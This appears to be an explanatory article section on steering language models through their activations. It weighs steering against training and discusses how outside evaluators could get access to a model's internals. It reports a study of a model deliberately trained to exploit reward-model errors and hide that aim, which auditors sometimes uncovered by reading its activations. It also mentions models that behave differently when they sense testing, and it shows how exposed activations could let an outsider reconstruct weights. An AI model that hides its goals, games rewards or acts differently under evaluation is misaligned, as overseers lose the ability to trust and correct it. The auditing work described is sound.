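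As of 2024, the publicly known voluntary outside audits had mainly used black-box access (Casper et al., 2024). Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, warned in May 2026 that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators may soon struggle to verify claims that people can keep control of advanced models. It says this could undermine the aims of the EU AI Act and of state laws in California and New York.

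EU rules give evaluators some access, but they don't clearly guarantee that evaluators can read or change activations:

- **The European Commission.** Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission evaluate general-purpose models and request access through an API or other appropriate technical means, including source code. This is broad enough to cover activations, but the article doesn't name them. Source code shows how a model works but doesn't contain its weights.
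- **Evaluators under the EU's code of practice.** The code that accompanies the Act expects developers to give outside evaluators appropriate access, without specifying what that means in practice.

Access to internals could be especially useful to evaluators who can't see the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit errors in reward models and to hide this. AI agents that could read its activations as text sometimes identified the hidden aim without access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. But the network that produced the text started as a copy of the model, so an evaluator would need either the weights or a developer willing to train the network.

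### Why not just train the model?

The people who can steer the strongest models can also afford to train them, but most people who would benefit from a cheap method can't steer those models. Goedecke calls steering a "middle class" idea for this reason. The middle class here is people with open-weight models, and even they can usually afford to train a small LoRA.

Some researchers doubt that steering is worthwhile even when access isn't a problem. Developers who know what behaviour they want could collect better examples or improve the reward, and let training determine how to change the model. Training can adjust every layer to suit the task, while a difference in means depends on a guess that subtracting two averages will isolate the right concept. The evidence in earlier sections mostly supports this criticism of the difference in means, which usually had a much smaller effect than training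 or a trained vector.

Steering could correct some of the mistakes training introduces, such as flattery learned from a reward for pleasing answers. But to steer against flattery, the developer still needs examples that separate honest answers from flattering ones, and could add the same examples to the training data.

Another reply is that steering lets developers use concepts the model has already learned. Training on a huge amount of text gives a model detailed representations of ideas that are hard to describe in a prompt or capture in a small dataset. If one of these representations matches the behaviour a developer wants, changing it directly could be more precise than training the whole model on examples.

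This argument fits some kinds of steering better than others. A sparse autoencoder feature comes from patterns in the model's activations. A vector from contrasting prompts depends partly on how the developer wrote the prompts, although it has fewer ways to fit accidental details than a fine-tuned model. A vector trained by gradient descent may not match any concept the model normally uses. Autoencoder features should therefore benefit most, but they did worst on AxBench, which suggests that matching a concept the model already uses isn't enough for good steering.

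The reply also depends on the model already having a suitable concept. Steering is likely to work best when the model's training covered the behaviour and the developer knows exactly what to aim for. Those conditions may hold for politeness or refusal, but they are less likely to hold for a future system's behaviour in situations nobody has anticipated, where a reliable alignment method would matter most.

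Goedecke similarly argues that a vector for intelligence might have to contain nearly as much information as the model's weights, so finding it would amount to training a smarter model. As an extreme case, someone could replace every activation in GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, with activations from a stronger model of the same design. The answers would improve, but the improvement would come from the stronger model. Goedecke also doubts that a vector could hold detailed knowledge of a large software project. This fits the results from image models, where vectors could add a person's general appearance but missed details.

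Steering has a clearer advantage over full fine-tuning and RLHF when a change should be temporary. Its advantage over LoRAs is smaller, because a server can also switch between LoRAs from one request to the next.

For developers with ample money and full access, the best reason to steer is to investigate a model during an audit, rather than to save on training. An auditor who weakens a model's awareness of being tested wants to know how that model would behave if it were less suspicious. Training it to be less suspicious would also change other things, so the auditor would be studying a different model. Steering disturbs the model too, but the auditor can vary the strength, compare the result with random directions, and return to exactly the same model afterwards.

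### What outsiders can use instead

Customers of closed models can use prompting instead of steering. Prompting works at least as well on many of the tasks in earlier sections, and a long prompt can describe exceptions that a single vector can't represent. However, a prompt is easier to override than a steering vector.

Some services also let customers change the probability of individual tokens. If the model gives token t the probability p(t), adding a number bₜ to its score gives:

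p′(t) = p(t)e^(bₜ) / Σᵤ p(u)e^(bᵤ)

The sum in the denominator covers every token u in the vocabulary. In the politeness example, the unsteered model gave "sorry" a probability of 26.8%. Adding 3 to the score for "sorry" alone raises this to 88.0%. At a strength of 1, the steering vector also added 3 to that score, but the probability rose only to 70.5% because the vector raised the scores of the other two words too.

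A fixed adjustment makes the odds of "sorry" about 20 times higher at every point in the answer, even midway through a sentence about delivery dates. A steering vector acts at an earlier layer, so the later layers can still take the context into account. Honesty is also harder to tie to particular words than politeness. The decoding methods described earlier can avoid a fixed adjustment if the service returns enough of the probabilities.

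Customers of services that run open-weight models may have another option if the service accepts uploaded LoRAs. A rank-1 LoRA adds (a·x)b to a layer's output, which is constant steering if a·x is always 1. Many language models have a direction u along which activations are large and nearly the same for every input. If their size along u is about c, and u has length 1, the customer can set:

a = u/c and b = αv

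Then a·x is close to 1 for every token, and the LoRA adds roughly αv, as long as the customer attaches it to a matrix that writes to the residual stream. The customer needs access to the activations once, to find u and v, and after that the service can run the model. This doesn't work for closed models, because the customer can't get their activations.

Casper and colleagues suggest giving researchers and evaluators remote access that lets them run white-box methods on the developer's servers without copying the weights. In one version, an auditor would have full access to a mock model and use it to write and test the steering code, which the developer would then run on the real model. The paper cites OpenAI's fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 as an existing service that works on a model's weights through an API. OpenAI is now closing this kind of service to customers.

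Remote access needs careful design because activations can reveal weights. Suppose an interface returns both the input x and the output Wx of a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix. With 4,096 inputs that are independent of one another, an outsider can arrange the inputs as the columns of X and the outputs as the columns of Y, and recover the matrix:

W = YX⁻¹

A document of a few thousand tokens could supply enough inputs. An interface that returned activations from only one layer, or only the result of an approved experiment, would make this much harder. The more freely evaluators can choose what to read, the more closely the developer has to check what they could reconstruct.

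Evaluators could also work at the developer's offices, where they could have full access to the model without taking a copy of the weights. Casper and colleagues compare this with nuclear inspections, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. On-site work is expensive, but it would let evaluators repeat the steering experiments in a developer's system card and choose their own vectors and controls.
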